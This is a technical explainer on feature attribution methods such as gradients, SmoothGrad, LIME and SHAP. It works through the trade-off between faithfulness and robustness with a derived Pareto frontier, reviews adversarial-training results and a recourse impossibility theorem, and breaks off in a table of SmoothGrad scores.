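# Faithfulness and robustness in feature attribution: what tunable hyperparameters can and cannot do

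## What do faithfulness, robustness and the optimal frontier mean?

Feature attribution methods explain a machine-learning model's output for a single input by giving each feature of that input a score for its part in the output. If a bank's model rejects a loan application, the features might be income, age and existing debt, and the attribution is three scores. In an image classifier, the features are pixels, and people usually view the scores as a heatmap.

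An attribution is faithful if its scores reflect what the model computes, and robust if similar inputs receive similar scores. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen et al., 2022) gives a practical reason for wanting each property. An unfaithful explanation leads users to wrong conclusions about the model. An explanation that changes abruptly between nearly identical cases also misleads users, because they tend to assume that the explanation of one case holds for the other. The two properties conflict when the model behaves differently on similar inputs, because faithful scores must then differ too. Every method strikes some balance between them, whether or not it was designed to.

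Tadesse, Hüyük and colleagues (2025), in *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations*, set out to give users control over that balance. They also examined how two popular methods, SmoothGrad and LIME, behave when a user varies their hyperparameters, which are settings that change the attribution scores without changing the model. In an appendix, they added SHAP, another popular method, which did worse on both properties for some test functions. They suggested that this might be because SHAP has no tunable hyperparameters, and left the question to future work.

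Whether that suggestion holds depends a good deal on definitions, and the field has no settled vocabulary. Subhash and colleagues found the same term used for different quantities and different terms for the same quantity.

### The model, its gradient and three methods

Here, a model is a function f that takes an input x, a list of D numbers, and returns a single number, such as a price or the probability of a class. Its gradient at x, written ∇f(x), is the list of D partial derivatives, each of which gives the rate at which the output changes when one feature changes slightly and the others stay fixed. The raw gradient attribution uses this list without further processing and has no hyperparameters.

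The running example is the model f(x) = x³, which has a single feature, at the inputs 1, 2 and 3. Its derivative is 3x², so the gradients are 3, 12 and 27. The figures for it below come from arithmetic that can be checked by hand, not from published results.

Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) noticed that the gradients of image classifiers can fluctuate sharply between images that no human could tell apart. Their method, SmoothGrad, adds random Gaussian noise separately to each of n copies of the input, then averages the gradients at these noisy inputs. The user chooses n and the standard deviation of the noise, here called the noise width δ.

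LIME approximates the model near one input with a linear model and uses its coefficients as the scores. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which introduced LIME, treats the input as a set of parts, such as words or image patches, that can be present or absent. LIME removes parts at random, runs the model on each altered input and fits the linear model to the results, giving more weight to samples closer to the original. The user chooses the number of samples, the width of the weighting, the number of features in the explanation and what counts as a part. Tadesse and colleagues used a simpler version for numerical inputs, which draws samples from a neighbourhood of width δ around the input and fits a linear model by least squares. Their formula has no sample weights or constant term.

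SHAP borrows the Shapley value from cooperative game theory, where it is a rule for dividing a payout among players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, start from the model's average output when no feature is known and then reveal the features one at a time. Each revelation shifts the expected output, and a feature's score is its shift, averaged over all possible orders. With M features, and with v(S) for the expected output when only the features in the set S are known, the score of feature i is

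φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ], summed over all sets S that do not contain i.

The scores and the starting average add up exactly to the model's output, a property called local accuracy. Lundberg and Lee showed that, for a fixed way of treating absent features, only one additive attribution has local accuracy and two further properties. The user still has to supply background data, the reference inputs from which SHAP takes values for the absent features, although this uniqueness is probably why SHAP seems to have nothing to tune.

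### Faithfulness: to what?

Take N inputs and write gₙ for the model's gradient at input n and wₙ for the attribution there. The faithfulness loss that Tadesse and colleagues used in their main comparison is

F = Σₙ ‖wₙ − gₙ‖²

where ‖·‖² stands for the sum of the squared entries of a vector. Lower is more faithful. The raw gradient has F = 0 by construction, since F simply takes the gradient to be the truth. Tadesse and colleagues defend this choice, which they call gradient matching, on the ground that many published faithfulness metrics reduce to it under particular conditions. Still, the gradient is a debatable standard. Smilkov and colleagues point out that a feature can have a strong effect on the output overall and yet a small derivative at the input in question, because the function has flattened out there. Any such weakness of the gradient passes into F.

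Function matching sets another standard. Multiply each score by the value of its feature, add up the products, and the sum should equal the model's output:

function-matching loss = Σₙ (wₙ · xₙ − f(xₙ))²

In the example, the scores 1, 4 and 9 have zero function-matching loss, because 1 × 1 = 1, 4 × 2 = 8 and 9 × 3 = 27, but their faithfulness loss is F = 4 + 64 + 324 = 392. The gradients 3, 12 and 27 have F = 0, but they give products of 3, 24 and 81 where the outputs are 1, 8 and 27, so their function-matching loss is 4 + 256 + 2916 = 3176.

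A more general definition comes from Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*. Choose a random perturbation I and subtract it from the input. The scores Φ(x) predict that the output will fall by I · Φ(x). Infidelity is the expected squared error of that prediction:

infidelity = E[ ( I · Φ(x) − (f(x) − f(x − I)) )² ]

The most faithful score now depends on the perturbation, even for one model at one input. At x = 2 in the example, let I be +1 or −1 with equal probability. The true falls in output are 8 − 1 = 7 and 8 − 27 = −19. A score of 12, the gradient, predicts 12 and −12, so its mean squared error is (25 + 49)/2 = 37. The best score is 13, with an error of 36. For very small perturbations, the best score is the gradient, 12. Yeh and colleagues prove this in general for perturbations of one feature at a time. If the perturbation always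 sets the input to zero, the best score is 4, the value that function matching gives.

Yeh and colleagues also construct a perturbation for SHAP, which switches features on and off with the weights of the Shapley formula. They show that under this perturbation, the attribution with the lowest infidelity, multiplied by the input, is the Shapley value. On real data, SHAP did have the lowest infidelity under this perturbation. A claim that one method is more faithful than another is therefore incomplete without the perturbation used to measure faithfulness.

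Gradients and SHAP scores also have different units. A gradient is a change in output per unit of the feature, while a SHAP score is an amount of output. If the model returns a probability and the feature is income in thousands of euros, the gradient is in probability per thousand euros and the SHAP score is in probability. Yeh and colleagues call the first kind local attributions and the second global attributions, and advise comparing them separately. F subtracts a gradient from an attribution, which makes sense only if both have the same units, so SHAP scores need to be converted before they are used in F.

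Other definitions are based on deleting features. *Comprehensiveness* is the drop in the model's output after removing the top-scoring features, and *sufficiency* is the drop after keeping only those features. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of such methods, lists both alongside completeness and treats the three as not equivalent. Completeness requires the scores to sum to the difference in output between the input and a reference input. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) examines cases in which definitions such as infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness rank the same two explanations in opposite order.

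### Robustness: against what?

The robustness loss in the comparison by Tadesse and colleagues adds up the differences between attributions over all ordered pairs of inputs:

R = Σₙ Σₘ Sₙₘ ‖wₙ − wₘ‖²

The weight Sₙₘ measures how similar inputs n and m are, and a lower R is again better. Because the pairs are ordered, each difference counts twice. With all weights equal to 1, the raw gradient in the example has differences of 9, 15 and 24, so R = 2 × (81 + 225 + 576) = 1764. Any attribution that gives every input the same score has R = 0. One such attribution is the constant 14, the average of the three gradients, which has F = 121 + 4 + 169 = 294.

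A great deal depends on the weights. In their main experiments Tadesse and colleagues set all of them to 1, on a grid of inputs with 100 values per feature between −5 and 5. Two inputs at opposite corners of the grid then count as much as two neighbours. In fact R with equal weights does not depend on where the inputs lie at all: one could shuffle the attributions among the inputs and R would stay the same. It measures the overall spread of the scores. (For their image experiments Tadesse and colleagues used weights that they derived from a Gaussian kernel, a function of the distance between inputs.)

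Measuring robustness locally can change which attribution counts as more robust. In the example, a local measure could give weight 1 to the neighbouring pairs (1, 2) and (2, 3) and weight 0 to the distant pair (1, 3). The raw gradient's loss then falls from 1764 to 612, since most of the total came from the distant pair. An artificial attribution with the scores 0, 16 and 0 has a loss of 1024 under either weighting, so it is more robust than the raw gradient with equal weights but less robust with local weights. People who speak of robust explanations mostly mean the local notion, such as whether the explanation stays similar for an applicant with a slightly different income. A finding about R with equal weights does not necessarily apply to local robustness.

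The best-known local measure is max-sensitivity, also from Yeh and colleagues. It is the largest change in the attribution within a distance r of the input:

max-sensitivity = max ‖Φ(y) − Φ(x)‖ over all y with ‖y − x‖ ≤ r

For the raw gradient of x³ at x = 2 with r = 1, the largest change is 27 − 12 = 15, at y = 3. With r = 0.1, it is only 1.23. Subhash and colleagues discuss the drawbacks of using a maximum, including that a few isolated points can determine it and that it does not limit how abruptly the attribution jumps inside the region. The alternatives in their survey include the average change over nearby inputs and local stability, which is the largest ratio of the change in attribution to the distance between the inputs.

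A constant attribution gets a perfect result on all these measures, even though it may have nothing to do with the model. Yeh and colleagues call such an attribution vacuous, and for this reason robustness is of little interest on its own. *Rethinking Robustness* (2025) raises the related complaint that existing metrics can unfairly penalise changes in an attribution. A change is appropriate when it reflects a change in the model's behaviour. R does not allow for this, because it compares attributions in the same way whether the model's outputs agree or are 1, 8 and 27.

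Robustness also has other meanings, including the robustness of the model's predictions, which is distinct from the robustness of its attributions. The model f(x) = 100x is highly sensitive, since its output changes a hundred times as fast as its input, but its gradient is 100 everywhere, so the attribution never changes. The output of f(x) = sin(1000x)/1000 always stays between −0.001 and 0.001, but its gradient, cos(1000x), swings between −1 and 1 over tiny distances.

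*A Survey on the Robustness of Feature Importance and Counterfactual Explanations* (Mishra, Dutta and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes robustness to changes in the input, the model, and the explanation method's hyperparameters, which include the random seed. The tests of input robustness it covers use only perturbations that leave the model's prediction the same or nearly so, a condition that R lacks. R and max-sensitivity vary the input but keep the method's settings fixed, so they don't measure stability under a new noise width or seed. Nobody wants the explanation to depend on the seed, but opinions differ on other hyperparameters. Subhash and colleagues hold that an explanation should ideally be insensitive to its hyperparameters, whereas a user who hopes to set the balance between faithfulness and robustness with a hyperparameter needs the explanation to be sensitive to that one.

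### The optimal frontier

An attribution, meaning the full set of scores for all the inputs, can be plotted as a point with F on the horizontal axis and R on the vertical. The ideal is the bottom left corner, where both losses are zero. An attribution is *dominated* when another is at least as good on both losses and better on at least one. The optimal frontier, or Pareto front, is the set of attributions that no other attribution dominates, so lowering either loss from a point on it means raising the other. Here are five attributions for the running example, with equal weights in R and the function-matching loss alongside.

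| Attribution | Scores at 1, 2, 3 | F | R | Function-matching loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 3, 12, 27 | 0 | 1764 | 3176 |
| Halfway between gradient and 14 | 8.5, 13, 20.5 | 73.5 | 441 | 1570.5 |
| Constant 14 | 14, 14, 14 | 294 | 0 | 794 |
| Constant 3 | 3, 3, 3 | 657 | 0 | 332 |
| Function matching | 1, 4, 9 | 392 | 196 | 0 |

On F and R, the constant 14 dominates the constant 3, which is equally robust but less faithful. It also dominates the scores 1, 4 and 9, which are less faithful and less robust. The raw gradient and the constant 14 are the two ends of the frontier, and neither dominates the other. The halfway attribution lies on the frontier between them, as the formula for the whole curve will show.

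The frontier covers every possible set of scores, not just those that some existing method produces, so it can expose a method as suboptimal even when no rival method does better. It is also relative to the losses. Put function matching on the horizontal axis instead of F and the scores 1, 4 and 9 become an end of the frontier, while all four other attributions in the table dominate the raw gradient. (Readers who consult Tadesse and colleagues should know that the inequality in their formula for Pareto optimality appears to run the wrong way. Their verbal definition, that an optimal explanation beats any other on at least one property, is the one to follow.)

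A method with a hyperparameter has one dot for each value of the hyperparameter. For SmoothGrad, we fix the noise width, compute the attributions for all the inputs, and plot the resulting F and R. Changing the noise width traces a curve that starts at the raw gradient, where the noise width is zero. The curve need not follow the frontier, and moving along it need not trade one loss for the other. With a finite number of samples, changing the random seed also moves the dots slightly, so the curve has some thickness.

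A method without a hyperparameter gives a single dot, and a user who wants a different balance needs a different method. That dot may well be on the frontier. For example, the raw gradient has no hyperparameter, and no attribution can dominate it on F and R, because every other attribution has an F above zero.

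## Why can an attribution not be both fully faithful and fully robust?

Only the raw gradient has F = 0, and only a constant attribution has R = 0 when every pair of inputs has a positive weight. Both losses can therefore be zero only if the gradient is the same at every input, as it is in a linear model. Tadesse and colleagues give the same condition for achieving faithfulness, robustness, smoothness (similar scores for similar features) and low complexity together. Even a linear model does not always allow all four. For example, the gradient of f(x) = 3x₁ + x₂ is constant, but it gives the two features scores of 3 and 1, so it is not fully smooth if the features are similar.

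The conflict depends only on the gradients at the chosen inputs. For example, sin(x) is nonlinear, but its gradient is 1 at 0, 2π and 4π, so a score of 1 for each of those inputs gives no loss of either kind. If we add the input π, where the gradient is −1, the two losses can no longer both be zero.

When robustness is measured locally, an attribution can be both faithful and robust at some inputs. The model f(x) = |x| has gradient −1 to the left of zero and 1 to the right. At x = 3, the gradient's max-sensitivity within a distance of 1 is zero, so the raw gradient is both exact and locally robust. At x = 0.5, the max-sensitivity is 2 because the neighbourhood includes points on both sides of the kink at zero. Networks with ReLU activations, which replace negative values with zero, are also made of linear pieces that meet at kinks. Yeh and colleagues point out that for the gradients of such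 networks, the ratio of the change in attribution to the distance between inputs may be unbounded.

When the gradient varies, the most faithful constant attribution is the mean gradient ḡ, which is 14 in the running example. It describes how the model responds on average over the inputs. But it gives every loan applicant the same explanation, whatever their income or debt, and people ask for a feature attribution because they want to know about one case.

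### The frontier for equal weights

There is a range of compromises between the raw gradient and the constant ḡ. When all the similarity weights equal 1, a short derivation from the definitions of F and R gives the best of them exactly. The derivation was made for this report, not taken from a published source.

Write w̄ for the mean of the attributions over the N inputs. With equal weights, the sum over pairs reduces to a sum over single inputs:

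R = 2N · Σₙ ‖wₙ − w̄‖²

So R measures how far the attributions spread around their own mean. F splits into two parts:

F = N‖w̄ − ḡ‖² + Σₙ ‖(wₙ − w̄) − (gₙ − ḡ)‖²

The first part is the error in the mean, and the second is the error in the deviations from the mean. There is no cross term, because deviations from a mean add up to zero.

The mean w̄ affects F but not R, because adding the same vector to the attribution at every input leaves the differences between attributions at different inputs unchanged. If w̄ differs from ḡ, shifting it to ḡ therefore improves faithfulness without changing robustness, so every attribution on the frontier has w̄ = ḡ.

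That leaves the deviations. Put all N of them into one long list and treat the list as a point in space. The origin is the constant attribution, which has no deviations. The raw gradient is another point, at a distance of √V from the origin, where

V = Σₙ ‖gₙ − ḡ‖²

Any other attribution with the right mean is a third point. Its distance from the origin is √(R/2N), and its distance from the raw gradient is √F. Going from the origin to the raw gradient by way of this third point can't be shorter than going straight, so

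√F + √(R/2N) ≥ √V

The two sides are equal only when the third point lies on the straight line between the other two. The attributions on the frontier are therefore

wₙ = ḡ + a(gₙ − ḡ), with a between 0 and 1

and their losses are F = (1 − a)²V and R = 2N·a²·V. At a = 1 this is the raw gradient, and at a = 0 it is the constant ḡ.

In the running example, the gradients deviate from 14 by −11, −2 and 13, and V, the F of the constant 14, is 294. Setting a = 1/2 halves these deviations and gives the halfway attribution from the earlier table, 8.5, 13 and 20.5. Its F of 73.5 is a quarter of V, and its R of 441 is a quarter of the raw gradient's. As a check, √73.5 + √(441/6) and √294 both equal about 17.15.

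The frontier is curved, and a small step away from either end improves one property much more than it worsens the other. At a = 0.9 the scores are 4.1, 12.2 and 25.7. R has fallen by 19 percent, to about 1429, while F has risen to only 2.94, which is 1 percent of its value for the constant 14. At a = 0.1, F is 19 percent lower than for the constant, and R is only 1 percent of the raw gradient's. A user who wants a little more robustness than the raw gradient offers should be able to get it with almost no loss of faithfulness. If a method loses much more than this, the extra loss comes from the method rather than from the conflict between the two properties.

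### A two-part test

The derivation gives a way to check any set of attributions. With equal weights, the set is on the frontier only if

1. its mean equals the mean gradient, and
2. its deviations from that mean are the gradient's deviations, all shrunk by one common factor between 0 and 1.

The scores 1, 4 and 9, which have no function-matching loss, fail the first condition because their mean is 4⅔ instead of 14. They meet the second because their deviations from the mean are a third of the gradient's. Adding 9⅓ to each score puts them on the frontier, leaving R at 196 and reducing F from 392 to about 131. The wrong mean therefore accounted for two thirds of their faithfulness loss without improving robustness.

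The evenly spaced scores 8, 14 and 20 fail in the other way. Their mean is 14, but their deviations from it are −6, 0 and 6, which no single factor can produce from −11, −2 and 13. Their losses are F = 78 and R = 432, and the same R is possible on the frontier with an F of about 75. The excess is much smaller than in the previous case, so scores can fail the test and still be close to the frontier. The size of the failure is the gap between √F + √(R/2N) and √V, which is 0.2 for 8, 14 and 20, but 8.4 for 1, 4 and 9.

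The factor must also be at most 1, because a larger factor would exaggerate the gradient's deviations and make the attribution less faithful and less robust than the raw gradient.

Only the first condition holds for all weights. R depends only on differences between scores, so a wrong mean raises F without lowering R. The common factor in the second condition requires equal weights. Under the earlier local weights, which count the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 3) but not (1, 3), the halfway scores 8.5, 13 and 20.5 have R = 153 and F = 73.5. The scores 8.3, 13.3 and 20.4 improve both, giving R = 150.8 and F = 73.3. Local weights penalise a change between neighbours more than a steady drift across the whole range, so the best attributions smooth these two kinds of variation by different amounts.

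The test applies to the main comparison by Tadesse and colleagues, which used equal weights, but its second part does not apply to their image experiments. It applies to a set of attributions, not to a single score. Without the input 3, the mean gradient in the example would be 7.5, and the constant 14 would no longer be on the frontier. Tadesse and colleagues similarly observe that optimising the robustness of an explanation at even one input requires assigning explanations to many others. A method that uses only the surroundings of a single input cannot compute the mean over all the inputs, so it would reach the frontier only by luck or because the model has a convenient shape.

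### What if the gradient is the wrong target?

The derivation also works for targets other than the gradient. If we measure faithfulness by infidelity, with a perturbation of +1 or −1, the best scores for x³ are 4, 13 and 28. The infidelity of any other score exceeds the minimum by the square of the score's distance from the best one. The frontier keeps its shape but now runs from 4, 13 and 28 to the constant 15.

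Yeh and colleagues conclude that sensitivity and infidelity need not trade off, because smoothing an existing attribution can improve both. This seems to contradict the argument above, as well as 2023 work by Tan and Tian, which Tadesse and colleagues cite as having shown that faithfulness and robustness do trade off. Both conclusions can be right. Under infidelity, the raw gradient is no longer an end of the frontier, so there may be room to improve on it in both respects. In the example, the scores 4.55, 13.1 and 27.35 have lower infidelity and lower R than 3, 12 and 27. Once an attribution has reached the frontier, though, it can't be improved in both respects at once.

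### The model sets the size of the trade-off

V depends on the model and the inputs, not on the attribution method. It fixes both ends of the frontier, since the constant ḡ has F = V and the raw gradient has R = 2N·V. A model whose gradients vary less across inputs has a smaller V and a milder trade-off.

One could therefore change the model instead of the attribution method. The least-squares line through the outputs 1, 8 and 27 is 13x − 14. Its gradient is constant, so V = 0 and there is no trade-off, but it misses the three outputs by 2, 4 and 2. A model halfway between x³ and this line has gradients of 8, 12.5 and 20 and a V of 73.5, a quarter of the original, and it misses the outputs by 1, 2 and 1. Its raw gradient has F = 0 and R = 441, whereas an attribution for x³ with R = 441 has an F of at least 73.5. The halfway model's predictions are less accurate, but F doesn't measure that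 error because it compares an attribution only with the model it explains.

V also depends on the scale of the outputs, so dividing a model's output by 10 divides V by 100 without making the attributions any steadier relative to their size. Dividing V by the sum of the squared gradients allows a fairer comparison between models, and gives 33 percent for x³ and 12 percent for the halfway model.

### Does adversarial training make gradients steadier?

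Adversarial training is the best-studied way of changing the model. For each training example, it looks for the small alteration that most increases the model's error, then trains the model to predict the altered example correctly. It is meant to protect predictions from manipulation, but it may also make the gradients more stable.

In an appendix, Yeh and colleagues explain why to expect this. A model's second derivatives measure how fast its gradient changes. If the norm of the matrix of second derivatives is at most L everywhere within a distance r of the input, the gradient's max-sensitivity over that neighbourhood is at most L·r. For x³ at x = 2 with r = 1, the second derivative 6x is at most 18, so the bound is 18, and the true value is 15. They derive a similar bound on the gradient's infidelity, proportional to L². Lower curvature should therefore improve both faithfulness and robustness.

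They then prove, for binary classifiers, that the adversarial loss is at most the ordinary loss plus two penalties, one on the size of the gradient and one on the size of the second derivatives. From this they infer that adversarial training in effect penalises curvature. The theorem does not establish this, because training lowers the adversarial loss, which can be small even when its upper bound is large. Experiments are needed to show whether the curvature falls.

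Their experiment compared an ordinary network with an adversarially trained one on the MNIST handwritten digits. They averaged over 50 images and multiplied the gradient by the input to make it comparable with SHAP. "Square" in the table is an attribution they optimised for the same infidelity measure, which is based on how the output changes when square patches are removed from the image.

| Attribution | Max-sensitivity, ordinary | Max-sensitivity, adversarial | Infidelity, ordinary | Infidelity, adversarial |
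|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2.32 | 0.21 | 2.42 | 0.36 |
| SHAP | 0.35 | 0.23 | 1.20 | 0.14 |
| Square | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.46 | 0.06 |

All the figures improve, but two of the comparisons need care. The paper's main results give the max-sensitivity of the same gradient attribution on MNIST as 0.56, not 2.32, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. Measured from 0.56, the improvement is a factor of less than 3 instead of 11, which is still large.

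The other concerns infidelity, which is in squared units of output and so falls whenever a model's outputs react less to perturbations. Square is close to the best possible attribution on this measure, so most of its remaining infidelity must come from the model. Square's infidelity fell by a factor of nearly 8 and the gradient's by nearly 7, so the gradient came no closer to the best attainable value in relative terms. I read the table as showing that adversarial training made the attributions steadier and the model easier to approximate, without making the gradient a better choice among attributions.

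### Stable against what?

Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, trained image classifiers in three ways: ordinarily, adversarially, and adversarially with an extra block that blurs the values in an early layer of the network. The datasets were FMNIST (small grey pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) and ImageNette (larger photographs from ten easily distinguished classes). They computed the raw gradient and integrated gradients, a method that averages the gradient along a straight line from a blank image to the input. They averaged each result over 1000 test images that all three versions of the model classified correctly.

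For a single-layer model, f(x) = H(w · x), they show that the gradient changes between two inputs by at most the largest value of |H″|, times ‖w‖², times the distance between the inputs. The bound depends on the model's curvature, as in the theory of Yeh and colleagues.

Bhusal and colleagues measured stability in two ways. To test stability against input changes, they added noise to an image without changing the predicted class, and compared the heatmaps from before and after using a standard index of structural similarity. Adversarial training improved this kind of stability on all three datasets, and the blurring block improved it further.

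The other measure, relative output stability, divides the relative change in the attribution by the change in the model's logits, the class scores before conversion into probabilities. The score is the largest value of this ratio over nearby inputs with the same predicted class, and lower is better. Adversarial training made this score worse. The table gives the figures for the raw gradient, next to the accuracy on unaltered images.

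| Dataset | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, adversarial | Output stability, ordinary | Output stability, adversarial | Output stability, adversarial with blurring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMNIST | 89.9% | 79.9% | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.9% | 80.5% | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| ImageNette | 96.3% | 70.8% | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |

With integrated gradients, the loss of output stability ranged from clear on FMNIST (from 7.26 to 9.19) to negligible on ImageNette (from 5.56 to 5.60). The results come without margins of error, so the smallest differences may be noise.

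Bhusal and colleagues interpret the figures as a sign that explanations can fluctuate even when the logits hardly move. They may be right, but the ratio can also rise while the attribution becomes steadier. Suppose an ordinary model's attribution changes by 20 percent when its logits change by 0.1, which gives a ratio of 2. After adversarial training, the attribution changes by only 10 percent, but the logits change by 0.04, so the ratio rises to 2.5. Adversarial training is meant to keep predictions stable, so we would expect the denominator to shrink. It can also inflate the numerator, which divides the change in each pixel's score by the score itself, because it concentrates the attribution on fewer pixels and leaves more scores close to zero.

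R has no denominator of either kind, so a worse output stability does not mean a worse R.

Bhusal and colleagues measured faithfulness by removing the highest-scoring pixels and recording the effect on the model's output. The raw gradient's score (higher is better) changed little, going from 0.22 to 0.21 on FMNIST and from 0.20 to 0.23 on CIFAR-10, and staying at 0.13 on ImageNette. Accuracy fell by about 10 percentage points on the two smaller datasets and 25 on ImageNette, much as it did in the straight-line example. Neither experiment measured V, so it is likely but not established that adversarial training shrinks the frontier as defined here. Someone who has to explain a bank's existing model also can't retrain it.

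### An impossibility result without squared losses

*Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2022) proves a related conflict without using squared distances, which suggests that the conflict is not just a result of defining F and R with them. The theorem replaces faithfulness with *recourse*, the use of an explanation to find out how to change a decision. For example, a rejected loan applicant might use an explanation to learn which changes would get the loan approved.

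Each user can move their input by at most a certain distance, here called their reach, and may be unable to change some features. Each user also has a goal, such as a positive decision or a credit score that is higher by some amount. An attribution *provides recourse* if, whenever some reachable input achieves the user's goal, the attribution points toward such an input. Its length doesn't matter, and if several directions work, any of them is acceptable. If no reachable input achieves the goal, the attribution can be anything.

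Robustness here means only that the attribution is continuous. It can change at any rate as the input moves, but it cannot jump. Fokkema and colleagues use weak requirements for both faithfulness and robustness, which makes their impossibility result stronger.

The theorem holds for any positive reach and any goal that depends only on the model's output before and after the change. At least one pair of before and after outputs must meet the goal, and a user who starts at the first output of that pair must not have met it already. The user must also be free to move along some line segment longer than the reach. Under these conditions, there is a continuous model for which no continuous attribution provides recourse.

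The function f(x) = x² illustrates their proof idea. Suppose the user wants to raise the output by at least 1 and can change x by at most 2. Moving left by 2 changes the output by 4 − 4x, which is enough if x is at most 3/4. Moving right by 2 changes it by 4 + 4x, which is enough if x is at least −3/4. So only a move to the left works below −3/4, where the score must be negative, and only a move to the right works above 3/4, where it must be positive. A continuous score must therefore pass through zero somewhere in between. Recourse is available there in both directions, but a score of zero doesn't indicate either one.

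The full proof has to cover every goal of the permitted kind, so Fokkema and colleagues construct a model to fit the goal. If users can move up to 8 units, for example, the model's output has one value up to 6 units from the centre on either side, changes between 6 and 7 units, and has the value the user wants from 7 units on. A user 4 units to the right of the centre can reach that value only by moving right, and a user 4 units to the left only by moving left. Everyone between them can reach it in at least one direction, so the earlier argument about zero still applies. For models with many features, they make the output vary in the same way along the line segment.

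The argument uses only the score's sign and continuity, so no choice of metric, weights or units can avoid its conclusion. The frontier, in contrast, changes with the definitions of F and R.

### How far does the theorem reach?

The two results are independent. If f(x) = x³ and a user wants a higher output, increasing x always helps. The constant attribution 14 therefore provides recourse wherever recourse exists, and it is perfectly robust, although its F is 294. For f(x) = x², the raw gradient 2x has F = 0 and is continuous, so it must fail to provide recourse somewhere, and it does so at x = 0. So an attribution can be as faithful as F allows and still fail to help someone change the outcome.

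That failure occurs only at x = 0, but Fokkema and colleagues show a case where it matters. They made 53 versions of one profile picture with different contrasts, and built a simple model that accepts a picture if the squared difference in average brightness between the person and the background is large enough. This is x² again, with the difference in brightness as x. Every method they tried gave a flat heatmap for one rejected picture. Gradient methods, including SmoothGrad, gave zero for every pixel, SHAP gave a barely visible negative value everywhere, and one variant of LIME gave a large positive value everywhere. Making the whole picture lighter or darker does not change the contrast. The user could have increased it by darkening the background, but no heatmap showed this.

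The theorem is weaker on a finite list of inputs, because any scores assigned to separate inputs fit some continuous function. Continuity alone therefore does not constrain F or R on a grid. The theorem also does not measure how severe the conflict is. It only establishes what is possible, so it does not distinguish an attribution that must fail at one point from one that must fail over a wide region.

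Fokkema and colleagues also prove that there is no conflict when the user wants a favourable class and the favourable inputs form a convex region, meaning one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. The attribution can then point to the nearest favourable input, which is unique and changes continuously as the user's input changes. This covers linear classifiers, which were also exceptions for F and R, and some curved ones. For example, if the favourable inputs lie inside a circle, every user outside it has a single nearest point on the circle. But if the favourable inputs lie outside the circle, a user at the exact centre has no single nearest exit, and two users just either side of the centre get opposite advice.

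A randomly placed user almost never sits exactly on such a point of ambiguity. Fokkema and colleagues warn against taking comfort from this, because everyone close to such a point has a near neighbour who gets very different advice. When the purpose is recourse, they would give up robustness first. They also suggest giving the user all the directions that work instead of a single attribution. In the valley, a user who walks from left to right would then see "left", then "left or right", and then "right", so the advice would never switch directly from one direction to the other.

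## What does SmoothGrad's noise width do to the balance?

Users of SmoothGrad tend to widen the noise when a heatmap looks too speckled to read. The effect on faithfulness and robustness varies. For some models, wider noise has roughly the expected effect of making the attribution more robust and less faithful, which lets the user trade faithfulness for robustness. For others, it lowers faithfulness without changing robustness, or makes both worse. Some published experiments report that it improves both.

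### Averaging gradients is the same as blurring the model

For an input x and n random noise vectors ε₁, …, εₙ, SmoothGrad's average of the gradients is

w(x) = (1/n) · Σᵢ ∇f(x + εᵢ)

Suppose SmoothGrad averages the gradient of x³ around the input x = 2 using just two noise values, +1 and −1. The gradient, 3x², is 27 at x = 3 and 3 at x = 1, so the average is 15, while the gradient at x = 2 is 12. The average is higher because 3x² curves upward, so it rises more from 2 to 3 than it falls from 2 to 1.

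As n grows, the average approaches the expected gradient. Averaging and differentiating can swap places, so the expected gradient is also the gradient of

f_δ(x) = E[ f(x + ε) ]

This is a blurred copy of the model, and its output at each point is a weighted average of the original model's outputs around that point. Yeh and colleagues also note in an appendix that if a model averaged its own predictions over noisy copies of the input, its gradient would be the SmoothGrad attribution. For x³ and δ = 1, the blurred copy is x³ + 3x. At x = 1, 2 and 3, it outputs 4, 14 and 36, while the original outputs 1, 8 and 27.

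SmoothGrad with many samples is therefore a perfectly faithful explanation of a slightly different model, a blurred version of the original. Its faithfulness to the original depends on how much the blurring changes the gradient. Smilkov and colleagues considered the sharp fluctuations in a network's gradient essentially meaningless. If they are, a local average is more informative than the gradient at any single point. They also allowed that a speckled map might accurately describe what the network does. The loss F is consistent with this second view, since it counts every departure from the raw gradient as an error.

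### The comparison on test functions

Tadesse and colleagues ran SmoothGrad, LIME and three methods that target several properties at once on eight formulas with known gradients. The formulas include a sum of cubes, a sum of sines, a sum of exponentials, and mixtures of waves with other terms, such as x²/10 + sin 3x for each feature. The main experiments used the equal weights and the grid described earlier, and the grid contains a million inputs when there are three features. For SmoothGrad, they varied δ and plotted F against R.

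On the sum of cubes, they found that R did not depend on δ, so wider noise only made the attributions less faithful. On the sum of exponentials and the sum of sin(e^(x/10)), wider noise could make both losses worse. They concluded that a larger δ does not always improve robustness, contrary to the usual view, and pointed out that earlier support for that view came from studies that defined robustness locally.

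They reported these results as observations from plots, but the results follow exactly from the blurred model. The calculations here are not from their paper, and they assume enough samples for the average to converge. Most of the test functions are sums with one term per feature, so the single-feature formula gives each feature's score.

| Function | Raw gradient | SmoothGrad score | F as δ grows | R as δ grows |
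|---|---|---|---|---|
| x² | 2x | 2x | stays at 0 | unchanged |
| x³ | 3x² | 3x² + 3δ² | rises | unchanged |
| eˣ | eˣ | e^(δ²/2) · eˣ | rises | rises |
| sin x | cos x | e^(−δ²/2) · cos x | rises | falls towards 0 |
| x²/10 + sin 3x | x/5 + 3 cos 3x | x/5 + 3e^(−9δ²/2) · cos 3x | rises | falls, but not to 0 |

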